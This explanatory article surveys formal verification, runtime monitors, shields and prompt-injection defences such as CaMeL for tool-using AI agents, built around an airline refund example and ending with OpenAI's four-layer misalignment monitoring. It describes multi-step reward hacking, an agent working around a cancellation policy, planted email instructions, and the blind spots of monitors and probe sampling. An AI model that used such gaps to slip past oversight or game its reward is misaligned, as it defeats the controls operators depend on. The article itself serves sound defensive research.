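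The verifier also needs a description of what each tool does, called a contract. The *precondition* states what must be true of the inputs before the call, and the *postcondition* states what the tool guarantees about the result. For example, a payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number.

Airline policy adds rules about sequences of calls. The rule about flown trips reads, in symbols:

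∀c ∈ Cancel, ∃c′ ∈ NoFlown: c′ ≺ c, c′.reservation = c.reservation, c′.result = true.

Before every cancellation, the plan must include a call that checks the same reservation and confirms that nobody has flown any of it. Another rule requires the refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent can't make up a figure.

### Three checks and a repair loop

The verifier works out what must be true at each state from the guards and postconditions on the way there, without running the plan. It then checks three things.

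- **Tool contracts:** Whatever happened earlier, every call must satisfy its tool's precondition.
- **Progress:** The agent must be able to reach every state and must never get stuck. The guards "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover every case. If the first had been "less than 24", the agent would have had no next step for a customer who booked exactly 24 hours ago.
- **Policy compliance:** Every path must obey every policy rule. The verifier keeps an imaginary log of the calls along each path, with their order, inputs and results, and compares it with the rules at each end state.

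The cancellation plan fails the third check because the log on the path to "Done" contains a cancellation but no check of whether the flight has already been flown. Dafny, an existing program for proving properties of software, reports the error before the agent calls any tool.

Soteria then reports the failed rule to the agent, which revises the plan and tries again, up to eight times. An obvious repair is to add a step after the lookup that checks whether the flight has already been flown, and to cancel only if it has not. If no version passes every check, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified plan and a warning about the unproved rules.

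Shorter plans are easier to get right. He and colleagues let the agent build its plan from sub-plans that had already passed verification, such as "cancel" and "refund", each of which counts as a single step with its own contract. This reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8. In the airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without sub-plans.

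### What verification added

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 for the airline, 114 for an online shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks such as editing files and documents. They used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and compared Soteria with three other guardrails and with no guardrail. With Soteria, no agent broke a rule in any task, so conformance was 100%. The highest conformance without Soteria was 93%.

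A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. By this measure, Soteria beat the best alternative by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. The largest gain was for Opus in the online shop, from 46.5% to 90.4%. Without a plan, Opus often collected everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. Much of the gain therefore probably came from having a plan that specified when to act.

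Soteria's gains are less clear in other tests. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria. Soteria came out ahead only because the unguarded agent broke rules in most of the tasks it completed. The researchers also repeated the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three retries instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, which checks rules only at runtime, averaged 48.0%, but their confidence intervals overlapped.

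Soteria also includes a runtime check, which compares each proposed call with the rules and blocks any that would break one. He and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time and measured conformance on the airline tasks:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 54% |
| With verification | 80% | 56% |
| With verification and sub-plans | 80% | 58% |
| With the runtime check as well | 100% | 100% |

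Most of the improvement came from the runtime check. Verifying plans did little by itself because the agents could still depart from them, as agents usually did in the study by Oota and colleagues. The runtime check also blocks violations when the agent starts with a plan that was never fully verified.

Checking the plan in advance is more useful for rules about what must happen later. One Toolathlon rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. Writing the file doesn't break this rule, so the runtime check has nothing to block at that point, and by the end of the task it can only report that the agent didn't read the file back. The verifier can reject a plan that reaches a successful end without that step.

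Verification also raises the cost of conversational tasks, because the agent writes a new plan at each turn. The average cost of an airline task with Opus rose from $0.32 without a guardrail to $0.80. On Toolathlon, where the agent needed only one plan per task, the average cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### Conformance to a written specification

The 100% figure is measured against 98 formulas across the three benchmarks. A language model drafted the formulas, and the researchers then spent a few hours per benchmark comparing them with the written policies, clause by clause. They still found wrongly encoded and missing rules when they audited the results. Soteria uses the same formulas to block calls and to count violations, so an agent can break a rule that is missing from them and still score 100%.

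A formula can also fail to capture the purpose of a rule. In one test without a guardrail, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, because the policy allows business-class cancellations. The agent received full credit on the benchmark, but He and colleagues consider this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Yet their cancellation formula accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup shows as business class, so an agent could apparently satisfy it by looking the reservation up again after the upgrade.

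The proof assumes that the tools do what their contracts state. If the tool that checks whether a passenger has flown uses yesterday's data, a verified plan can still refund someone who flew this morning. The verifier also accepts only plans without loops, which rules out some sensible procedures.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) sorts methods for verifying plans into model checking, static analysis, theorem proving and review by a language model. Model checking searches the states of a formal model for a violation. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) applies it to plans written in ordinary language, after a language model has translated both the plan and the rules into formal notation. An airline could use this with an agent that can write plans only in English. But the proof covers the translation, not the original plan. If the translator adds a check of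 whether a flight has already been flown, which the agent left out, the checker will approve a plan that the agent never made.

### When consequences depend on the outside world

Soteria's rules concern tool calls and the data that passes between them. A rule such as "never leave a passenger stranded" also depends on which flights run and what other customers do. To check a plan against such a rule, the airline needs a world model.

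*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework for such checks. It combines a world model with a safety specification that defines acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

They argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles under the same conditions. But people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and the result may then no longer hold.

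The world model could be a simulator that nobody can interpret, a causal model that experts have audited, or, most ambitiously, a model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. The framework also allows guarantees that hold in every possible world and so need no world model. *Containment Verification* (2026) does something similar for software. It assumes that the AI may output any action and proves that the surrounding program keeps events at the system's boundary within the specification. The proof doesn't depend on the AI's goals or abilities, but it covers only events at the boundary, so if the airline permits its agent to send emails, the proof doesn't cover what people do after reading them.

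According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a world model's probability of error is at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that meets the specification in the model will also meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a 100-step plan, this minimum is about 90% with an error rate of 0.1% per step and about 37% with an error rate of 1%.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since 2024. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA stopped looking for a team to develop specialised AI for the framework because it expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), programme director Nora Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks countries are less likely than before to agree in time to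 deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where much of what needs modelling is software. Formally verified software components have already withstood sustained attacks by testers in an earlier American programme, including on a manned helicopter. But progress on software doesn't yet provide a model of everything a general-purpose agent can affect. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes world models with formal guarantees as still "challenging to construct".

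### Working backwards from a failure

An overseer with a world model can use *reachability analysis* to find dangerous actions without predicting exactly what will happen. The overseer starts from a set of failure states and works out which earlier states could lead to them. Control engineers developed this method for systems such as aircraft, and *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) describes its basic form.

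Suppose a customer wants to move to a later flight. The agent plans to cancel her seat, search for a new one, and pay for it, using one tool call for each step. The failure to avoid is that she has given up her old seat and the later flight is full. The airline's world model assumes that other customers buy at most one seat on that flight between two of the agent's calls. The airline can then work backwards:

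1. When the agent pays, at least one seat must be left.
2. Somebody may buy a seat between the search and the payment, so at least two must be left when the agent searches.
3. Somebody may also buy one between the cancellation and the search, so at least three must be left when the agent cancels.

If only two seats are left on the later flight, cancelling breaks no booking rule, but the agent can then no longer guarantee the customer a seat. A filter based on this analysis would block the cancellation. The agent could instead book the new seat before giving up the old one. But the filter depends heavily on the world model. If two seats can sell between calls, the agent needs five seats left before it cancels, and a filter that still required three would sometimes allow a cancellation that leaves the customer without a seat.

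A check that considers each call separately would miss this. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) makes the same criticism of many guardrails for language models, and contrasts them with self-driving systems that restrict a car's controls before it reaches a state from which it could crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines an agent's *safe set* as the states from which some safe sequence of actions still exists. While the agent is in this set, a guardrail can look for a safe alternative to a dangerous action instead of just refusing it.

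A robot's movement is much easier to model than a conversation. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies a reachability filter to a robot steered by a language model. The filter guaranteed that the robot avoided collisions, while a comparison method failed in some cases. For agents that use tools, *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) builds the filter from logs of past runs, so the true probability of each outcome need not be known. The filter limits the probability of an unsafe outcome during a task of bounded length, for any agent that obeys it. The researchers built one filter from a scripted agent's logs and also tested it with three language models. An airline that replaced its booking software would need new logs, because the old ones would describe a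 different environment.

### Modelling people and institutions

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but this showed only that the program was free of certain bugs, not that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

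People are even harder to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation, an overseer would have to know who might repost it and how their readers would react. Hatfield-Dodds adds in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can list possible behaviours instead of predicting exactly what each person will do. The verifier must then prove the plan safe for all of them. If the airline's agent asks a customer to confirm a cancellation, the model might list agreeing, refusing and not answering as her possible responses. A plan that cancels only after she agrees is safe in all three cases, and the airline doesn't need to know how likely each one is.

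*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* compares this with a model that correctly predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. It also suggests a runtime monitor that detects when observations contradict the model and switches to a simpler backup system. The verifier would then only have to prove that the backup could still recover control within the next few steps, which is easier than proving that the main system will always be safe.

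This is a good reply for rules that can hold whatever people do, such as a cap on refunds, which works regardless of what a customer writes. The reply is much less convincing for a rule such as "the agent's emails must never lead to harm". If the model includes recipients who react dangerously to an ordinary email, almost no email will pass. If it excludes them, the proof may rest on a false assumption.

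Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans in the world, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That seems right, but people might be unable to understand or check the AI's own model. Dalrymple and colleagues further point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. This is a reason to state those assumptions openly, but it doesn't make any of them true.

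Dickson may underestimate what narrower specifications can achieve. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless could require simulating a human body for years. A commenter on his essay points out that the actual proposals include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. Proving this wouldn't require simulating the body, but the proof wouldn't protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

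### Review by people and by other models

When no formula describes what could go wrong, somebody has to read the plan and judge it. For example, a supervisor at an airline can notice that a step in its AI agent's plan has nothing to do with the customer's request, or would give the agent access to records it doesn't need. She will find it harder to judge steps whose effects depend on facts she doesn't know.

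*PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that suggests painkillers for a headache. This is usually fine for a healthy adult but may seriously harm someone who takes anticoagulants. In the paper's system, one language model builds a profile of the user from earlier conversations, and another checks the agent's plan against safety criteria for that user. The second model can approve the plan, patch it by restricting how the agent uses its tools, or send it back for replanning. Wu and colleagues report that the whole system outperformed existing guardrails, but GPT-4o generated most of the test cases, so it could perform quite differently with real users.

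He and colleagues' experiments provide a more direct comparison. One of the rival guardrails, NeMo, had a language model read the full policy and judge each proposed call. On the airline tasks, this changed the share of tasks without violations as follows:

| | No guardrail | Model judges each call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 60% |
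| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 82% |

The judge was always the same model as the agent, so both may have missed the same problems. The judge also checked calls one at a time, while a reviewer with the whole plan would be more likely to notice a missing step.

On Toolathlon, the judge raised GPT-5.4-mini's conformance from 42% to 86%, but the share of tasks the model completed fell from 12% to 5%. An overseer therefore has to measure both how many violations a reviewer catches and how much useful work it prevents.

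There seems to be little direct evidence about how often people catch faulty agent plans or approve plans out of habit. The mistakes He and colleagues found in their formulas suggest that careful people miss errors even when they have hours to compare a short policy with its translation. A supervisor with a minute for each plan will probably miss more.

An airline can't tell from a supervisor's approval record how well she detects faulty plans from its AI agents. If one plan in 200 is faulty, a supervisor who approves every plan unread makes the right decision 99.5% of the time. The airline could instead add some deliberately faulty plans to her queue and count how many she rejects. If she rejected 40 out of 50, her true detection rate for faults of that kind would probably be between about 67% and 89%. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, and the airline would have to stop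 its agents from carrying out any planted plans she approved.

The airline can also give her less to read by having the verifier check the flown rule on every path. She would then judge only the wording of messages and any step that depends on the agent's discretion. Somebody still has to review the verifier's rules. Ammann expects people's attention to shift towards this kind of review as proofs become easier to produce, because a proof is no better than its specification and assumptions. ARIA is funding tools that would show reviewers edge cases and counterexamples.

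### Training agents to take steps an overseer can judge

A reviewer can only approve a plan sensibly if she understands the purpose of its steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning can make this difficult because it rewards early steps for their later results, whether or not anyone understands the connection. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by changing what the agent learns from.

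Suppose the airline trains its agent to get high satisfaction ratings at the end of conversations. The agent might learn to hint at compensation in its first message, because hopeful customers give better ratings. In ordinary training, the reward for the first step includes everything that follows:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where r_T is the final rating. In MONA, the agent learns from r₁ + a₁, where a₁ is an overseer's judgement of how good the first step is, including the consequences she expects. The later rating doesn't affect how training scores the first message, so the agent gains nothing from the hint unless the overseer approves of it.

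Farquhar and colleagues conclude that MONA can reduce *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns reward in an unintended way through a series of steps. They studied it in software development, loan applications and a simple grid world. In software development, for example, an agent that first writes tests and then the code to pass them could earn a high score by making the tests too easy. Under MONA, the agent would benefit from easy tests only if the overseer approved of them when the agent wrote them.

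This makes the agent depend on the overseer's foresight. If an unusual first step leads to better service but she doesn't see why, training won't teach the agent to take it. MONA also doesn't prevent the agent from exploiting a mistake she makes in judging a single step. If she approves compensation hints out of habit, the agent will learn to make them.

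## Restricting an agent to its approved plan while it runs

In tests by Oota and colleagues, agents usually departed from unenforced plans, so approving a plan gives the airline little protection by itself. The airline also needs a monitor between the agent and the booking system to allow or block each call before it takes effect, as Soteria's runtime check does.

### How a monitor decides on each call

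The monitor and the agent go through the same loop for every action:

1. The agent proposes a tool call and its inputs.
2. The monitor compares the call with a specification, which may be a set of rules, the approved plan or both. It also uses its record of what has happened so far.
3. The monitor allows the call, blocks it and returns an error, or stops the run.
4. If the call goes ahead, the monitor updates its record, and the agent continues.

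*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines such a monitor by a starting state and two functions. The first takes the current state and a proposed call and returns a verdict and a new state. The second updates the state after other events, such as the agent reading an email. For the rule about flown trips, the state can be a list of reservations that have passed the check. The monitor allows a cancellation only if the reservation is on the list, so it can enforce the rule without analysing the agent's reasons for cancelling.

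A monitor that enforces a plan also tracks which step the agent has reached. After the agent looks up the reservation, the cancellation plan permits only one next call, which calculates the hours since booking. If the agent tries to book a new flight at that point, the monitor blocks the call.

Blocking a call often lets the agent recover, for example by running the check it skipped. But if the agent asks for the records of twenty strangers, the airline may prefer to stop the run. Either way, the monitor has to receive every call and check them one at a time. If the agent submits two refunds for one reservation at once, and the monitor checks both against the same record, each will look like the first refund.

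Some violations appear only in the sequence of calls. Wang and colleagues describe a trading agent that does market research, consults a client, assesses the risk and makes a trade. Each step may comply with policy, but the sequence breaks a rule that someone independent must approve the trade after the analysis. Their system turns each rule into a small state machine, which changes state as events occur. They usually limit a rule to fewer than ten events, partly so that people can audit it.

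Language models are less reliable at this kind of bookkeeping. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) asked models whether a log contained event A followed later by event B. Smaller models became less accurate when about ten steps separated the events, and their accuracy dropped to near chance as the gap grew. The strongest models handled this check, but their accuracy fell in a similar way on a more complicated one.

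Alamdari and colleagues got better results by having a language model only label events, such as "the customer has confirmed", while an ordinary program applied the rule. With this setup, even small models found violations more accurately than much larger models working alone. The researchers produced the correct answers by running their own program on perfect labels. This is reasonable because the rules have exact meanings, but it doesn't account for mistakes in writing the rules.

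### Rules with "never" and rules with "eventually"

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that if a monitor watches a single run and its only power is to stop that run, it can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that something bad must never happen, such as "never cancel a trip that someone has started to fly". The monitor can enforce this rule by stopping the run before a call that would break it.

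A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, a company must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. The company complies whether it pays at once or months later, so a monitor can never report a violation. Their program therefore has three verdicts: satisfied, violated, and neither yet. An unpaid invoice stays in the third category for as long as the log continues. Stopping the agent would make things worse, because it would then never pay.

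A deadline lets a monitor detect a missed obligation. In one rule that Wang and colleagues describe, a manager must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds of the agent's request. If the bank has already acted on the request, the monitor can report the missing approval but can't prevent the transfer. Holding the transfer until the manager approves would turn the requirement into a safety rule that the monitor can enforce, but the customer might then wait indefinitely.

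Jay Ligatti and colleagues later showed that monitors can enforce more rules if they can also insert actions. The airline's software could itself transfer a customer to a human after ten calls, whatever the agent was doing. This is practical only because the transfer is simple; the monitor couldn't easily finish a complicated rebooking that the agent had abandoned.

Some obligations, like the Toolathlon rule about reading a file back, are easier to check in the plan. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that handles computer security alerts and must resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. They wrote seven flawed plans, each breaking a different rule. Their plan checker caught all seven before the agent used any tools, while a simplified monitor that judged each call separately caught only one. They chose the rules to show what such a monitor misses,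 so the result doesn't estimate how often it would miss violations in practice.

Schneider also pointed out that this kind of monitor can't precisely enforce rules about information flow. Whether an agent's email reveals something about a passenger depends on what the agent would have written if the passenger's details had been different, and the monitor observes only what the agent actually did. It can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as blocking all outgoing email after the agent opens a passenger's record, but this also blocks harmless messages.

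### Shields for learning agents

A monitor that responds only to a forbidden call may act too late, as in the earlier example of the customer who wanted a later flight. A shield applies the idea behind that example's reachability filter to agents that are still learning.

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. Without a shield, an agent that learns by trial and error will break rules while it discovers which actions earn rewards. To build a shield, a program uses the safety rules and a simplified model of the environment to work out which states are safe for the agent. The shield then permits only actions that keep the agent in those states.

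The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace any unsafe action the agent chooses with a safe one. Either method would let the airline train an agent on refunds without paying improper ones. But an agent that has never experienced the consequences of an improper refund may keep trying to pay them, so the airline would have to leave the shield in place after training.

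### Planning before reading untrusted data

Enforcing a plan does little good if an attacker has influenced it. Suppose an airline employee asks an agent to process a refund request that arrived by email. If the agent reads the email before making its plan, any instructions planted in the email could end up in the plan. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system in which the agent makes its plan before it sees the email to avoid this.

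CaMeL uses two language models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the employee's request and writes the steps as a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the email, extract the reservation number, look up the reservation, check that nobody has flown, cancel and refund. The reader extracts the number from the email but can't call tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the reader's answer in a variable and never shows it to the planner. An instruction planted in the email can therefore change the reservation number, but it can't add a step.

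A wrong reservation number could still do damage, so CaMeL's interpreter also tags every value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the tool's policy function checks the inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call. One of CaMeL's policies permits a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source. The airline could likewise require the account for a refund to come from the booking record, which would rule out an account number taken from an email.

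*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and messaging. Debenedetti and colleagues give 77% in a revised version of their paper, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL's main security result is a guarantee that planted instructions can't change which steps the plan contains. The guarantee doesn't depend on a model recognising the instructions, so it also covers new ones.

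Nikolaou and colleagues later ran CaMeL with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 of the tasks, CaMeL and the researchers' extended version of it both carried out plans that failed to do what the user wanted, which a better planner might fix. In another 17, both systems blocked the plan for breaking a security policy, even though there was no attack to stop.

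Tallam and Miller argue that CaMeL loses useful work by treating all untrusted data as equally risky. They would allow read-only actions after a basic check, ask for confirmation before changes to the user's own files, and keep the full checks for irreversible actions. They also object that CaMeL trusts whoever writes the request. This is a serious problem for an airline whose customers talk to the agent directly, because the planner would take its instructions from someone who may want a refund she isn't entitled to. CaMeL is a better fit when the user can be trusted, as with an employee who forwards an email.

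Other systems separate planning from untrusted data in different ways. *SPA* (2026) describes ACE, which withholds even the names and descriptions of the installed tools from its planner. The planner writes a plan using abstract tools based on the user's request, and a later stage matches them to real ones. F-secure generates its steps one at a time but never returns untrusted results to the planner.

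Planning everything in advance is harder when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that plans for AgentDojo tasks averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while their plans for desktop tasks averaged 41.1 and 39.7. About half of each desktop plan was fallback steps that the agent didn't need in a given run. On 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent could do, their agent that planned in advance succeeded 28% of the time on the first attempt, and at least once in five attempts on 57% of the tasks. A user would benefit from the extra attempts only if she could tell which one had worked and undo the others.

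### What counts as a departure from the plan

Dongol specifies exactly what such designs protect against. An agent departs from its plan when the language model makes a call or runs a program that the plan doesn't contain. Planted text can also corrupt a value the plan uses, without adding any call.

To judge whether this causes a leak, Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose language model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an outsider can learn from it only what she could have learned by sending some message to the reference agent. For example, suppose a user lets his assistant send his calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If planted text makes the assistant send the outsider the calendar, that isn't a leak, because she could have got it with an ordinary meeting request. If the text also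 makes the assistant send her a password-reset code, the code is a leak.

Dongol used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove or refute relative security for 25 small example agents. The main theorem is about a fence, a monitor that permanently removes certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. An agent with a fence is relatively secure for any plan if the fence covers every tool that planted text could cause the agent to call, each planted instruction causes only one call, and the timing of the model's lapses doesn't depend on private data. But an agent couldn't answer an email after reading it if the fence had removed its email tool.

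Approvals can avoid this drawback. If the supervisor approves one use of the refund tool without specifying which refund, another refund could use up her approval before the planned one. Dongol's results support approving the exact call, with its amount and recipient, although an outsider who can time the agent's messages may still learn something. An agent with CaMeL-style tags also passes in Dongol's model, but its monitor blocks the honest reply along with the dishonest one. The agent no longer passes if outsiders can see the blocked calls.

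These proofs cover only leaks. If planted text made the airline agent cancel a stranger's trip without revealing anything to the sender, the agent could still count as relatively secure. An agent whose monitor blocks every call could also count as relatively secure.

### Forecasting a violation

A monitor can also try to estimate whether the agent is about to break a rule. Alamdari and colleagues do this by having the model generate several possible continuations from the current point. If m is the number of continuations, then

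estimated risk = (continuations that break the rule) / m.

The system intervenes when the estimated risk of a violation within the next three steps exceeds a threshold. For example, if 4 of 10 continuations cancelled a reservation without the flown check, the estimate would be 40%, which would trigger an intervention at a threshold of 20%. But if a violation had a true probability of 5%, all 10 continuations would miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

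The researchers tested this in three text-based environments, with 40 runs of each method. The agents delivered packages by truck, prepared a meal, or mixed paints to make a particular colour. Their instructions repeated the rules at every step, such as delivering one package before another, but the agents still broke some of them. The researchers tried three interventions:

- **Resampling:** The system generates five outputs and uses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
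- **Reminder:** The system adds the rule at risk to the prompt and asks the model to check that it complies.
- **Substitution:** A copy of the model that has instructions only to obey the rules, and not to do the task, chooses the next output.

At least one of these methods reduced violations for every combination of model and environment, without a significant loss in task performance. The effect varied between models and environments, so a developer would still have to find out which method suits her agent.

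The forecast also can't account for what the booking system will return later, because in the published formula the model receives no new input after the first simulated step. For a rule such as the flown check, blocking an improper cancellation is more reliable than making it less likely. Forecasts are more useful when intervening at the last moment would be too late, for instance when an agent is running out of time to find a stranded passenger a seat.

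### Harm that the plan permits

Suppose the employee forwards an email from a passenger called Maria Silva, who wants to cancel the trip she booked this morning. The approved plan is to find her reservation, confirm that it is less than 24 hours old and that nobody has flown, cancel it, and refund the card on the booking. Two passengers called Maria Silva booked trips this morning, and the agent picks the wrong one, then follows the remaining steps correctly. A woman who didn't ask to cancel loses her trip and gets a refund, while the passenger who wrote the email gets nothing.

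A monitor that flags only departures from the plan can't catch this mistake. It raises an alert exactly when the agent's trajectory falls outside A(P), the set of all trajectories that plan P allows. The trajectory with the mistaken refund is inside A(P), so even a monitor that detects every departure would raise no alert.

The airline could narrow A(P) by requiring the sender's email address to match the one on the reservation. This would catch the mix-up only if somebody had thought of the rule beforehand, and it would turn away a customer who writes from her work address. The trading rule that Wang and colleagues describe also requires foresight, because their monitor can catch a harmful sequence of permitted steps only after someone has recognised the sequence as harmful and written a rule against it.

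Sometimes no rule about the agent's calls would be enough. If the right Maria Silva's former husband used her email account to cancel her trip, the calls would be identical to those for a request she had made herself. A monitor that checks only the calls would have to treat both cases the same way, so it would either miss the fraud or refuse an honest customer. To tell them apart, the airline would need information from elsewhere, which it could perhaps get by telephoning her.

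An agent is easier to misdirect when its plan has many branches. Foerster and colleagues found that misleading content on a screen could send an agent down a branch that its plan permitted but its user wouldn't have wanted. The extra checks they tried didn't reliably prevent this.

### Tight plans, loose plans and replanning

A plan can name the exact reservation, amount and card to refund, or it can let the agent refund any eligible customer however seems best. The tighter plan permits less harm but fails more often. If the card has expired, the agent has no permitted next step. Under the looser plan, it could send the money to another account, but that account might belong to someone else.

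Tight plans are more likely to be interrupted on longer tasks. If each call has a 2% chance of meeting something the plan doesn't allow for, a plan with forty calls will finish without interruption only about 45% of the time. The planner can add branches for foreseeable problems, as Foerster and colleagues did, but somebody has to check each added branch.

Some failures occur because a monitor compares actions too literally. In *PlanGuard* (2026), an isolated planner sees only the user's instruction and the available tools, and produces a reference set of actions to compare with the agent's. The planner might write a date as "last_week" and the agent as "lastweek", so PlanGuard has a second stage of checking because exact matching would reject this harmless call. An airline could avoid many such mismatches by specifying where a value must come from instead of the value itself, as Soteria's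 rule about refund amounts does.

When the plan fails, the agent needs a new one, which the airline must again approve or reject. The new plan may be less trustworthy than the original, because if the planner reads the email or a free-text error message to find out what went wrong, it loses the isolation that protected the first plan. The booking software could instead send the planner a code from a fixed list, such as "card expired", which leaves little room for planted instructions.

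Another option is to call the planner again at every step while hiding untrusted results from it. Foerster and colleagues tested this with Fides. It completed a similar share of tasks within five attempts, but its token overhead was 29.6 times the undefended agent's usage, compared with 1.88 times for the version that planned once.

The new plan may also need different permissions. Wang and colleagues re-evaluate an agent's permissions when its goal changes, and by default they deny changes that would move the agent into a higher-risk category. Dongol's results suggest returning withdrawn tools only in a fresh session, when the model's context no longer contains the untrusted text. The checker also has to account for what the agent has already done. If the agent has paid the refund but received an error message, a new plan could pay it again and still look correct to a checker that assumes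 nothing has been done yet.

A supervisor who has to approve every change may soon have too many requests to read carefully. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents which track where their data comes from needed fewer human interventions than a basic agent, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, while completing the same share of tasks. For an agent that also planned its actions to avoid policy violations, the factor was up to 2.9.

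The airline should also limit how often an agent can replan. Suppose its checker wrongly approves 1% of faulty plans, and an agent keeps submitting different faulty plans until one passes. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that a faulty plan passes within 50 attempts is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). With a limit of three attempts, the chance is about 3%, and a person can take over when the agent reaches the limit.

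## Monitoring working agents and responding in time

Developers let many agents choose their steps as they go, because nobody could list in advance every step of a software project that takes an agent two days. These developers then rely on monitors that examine the work in progress, and on people who can stop an agent before it does serious damage.

### OpenAI's four layers of review

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which the company posted on 29 October, describes how it monitors its own agents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains the four layers, which spend more computing power on cases that need closer scrutiny:

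| Layer | Who or what reviews | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Probes | The model's activations |
| 1 | A language model | Recent conversation, written reasoning and tool calls |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's wider history and the purpose of its task |
| 3 | An automated investigation | Network logs, system records and earlier incidents |

OpenAI sets the probes to catch as many problems as possible and accepts some false alarms. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to Layer 1. A bad run that the probes miss has only a 5% chance of being sampled. The sample is more useful for measuring how much the probes miss, because each violation in it suggests about 20 in all the unflagged activity. If the probes missed the same kind of misbehaviour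 45 times, the chance of at least one case being sampled would be about 90% (1 − 0.95⁴⁵).

Reinforcement learning runs for OpenAI's most advanced models and the company's internal use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. The probes may flag so much of this activity that using them first would save little work.

For these workloads, the Layer 1 reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. The second check makes sense because a summary may leave out evidence of a violation.

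If the reviewer flags something, the investigating agent can read transcripts from earlier context windows and run code in an isolated environment to check what happened. OpenAI uses one investigator for security incidents that may need intervention and another for behaviour that researchers may want to study. For sensitive work, Layer 3 then compares the agent's transcript with records from outside the conversation before deciding whether to alert a person.

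OpenAI's customers get a more limited version, which doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers, although it can pause some conversations and alert a customer's own security team. An airline that relied on it would therefore need its own staff to respond.

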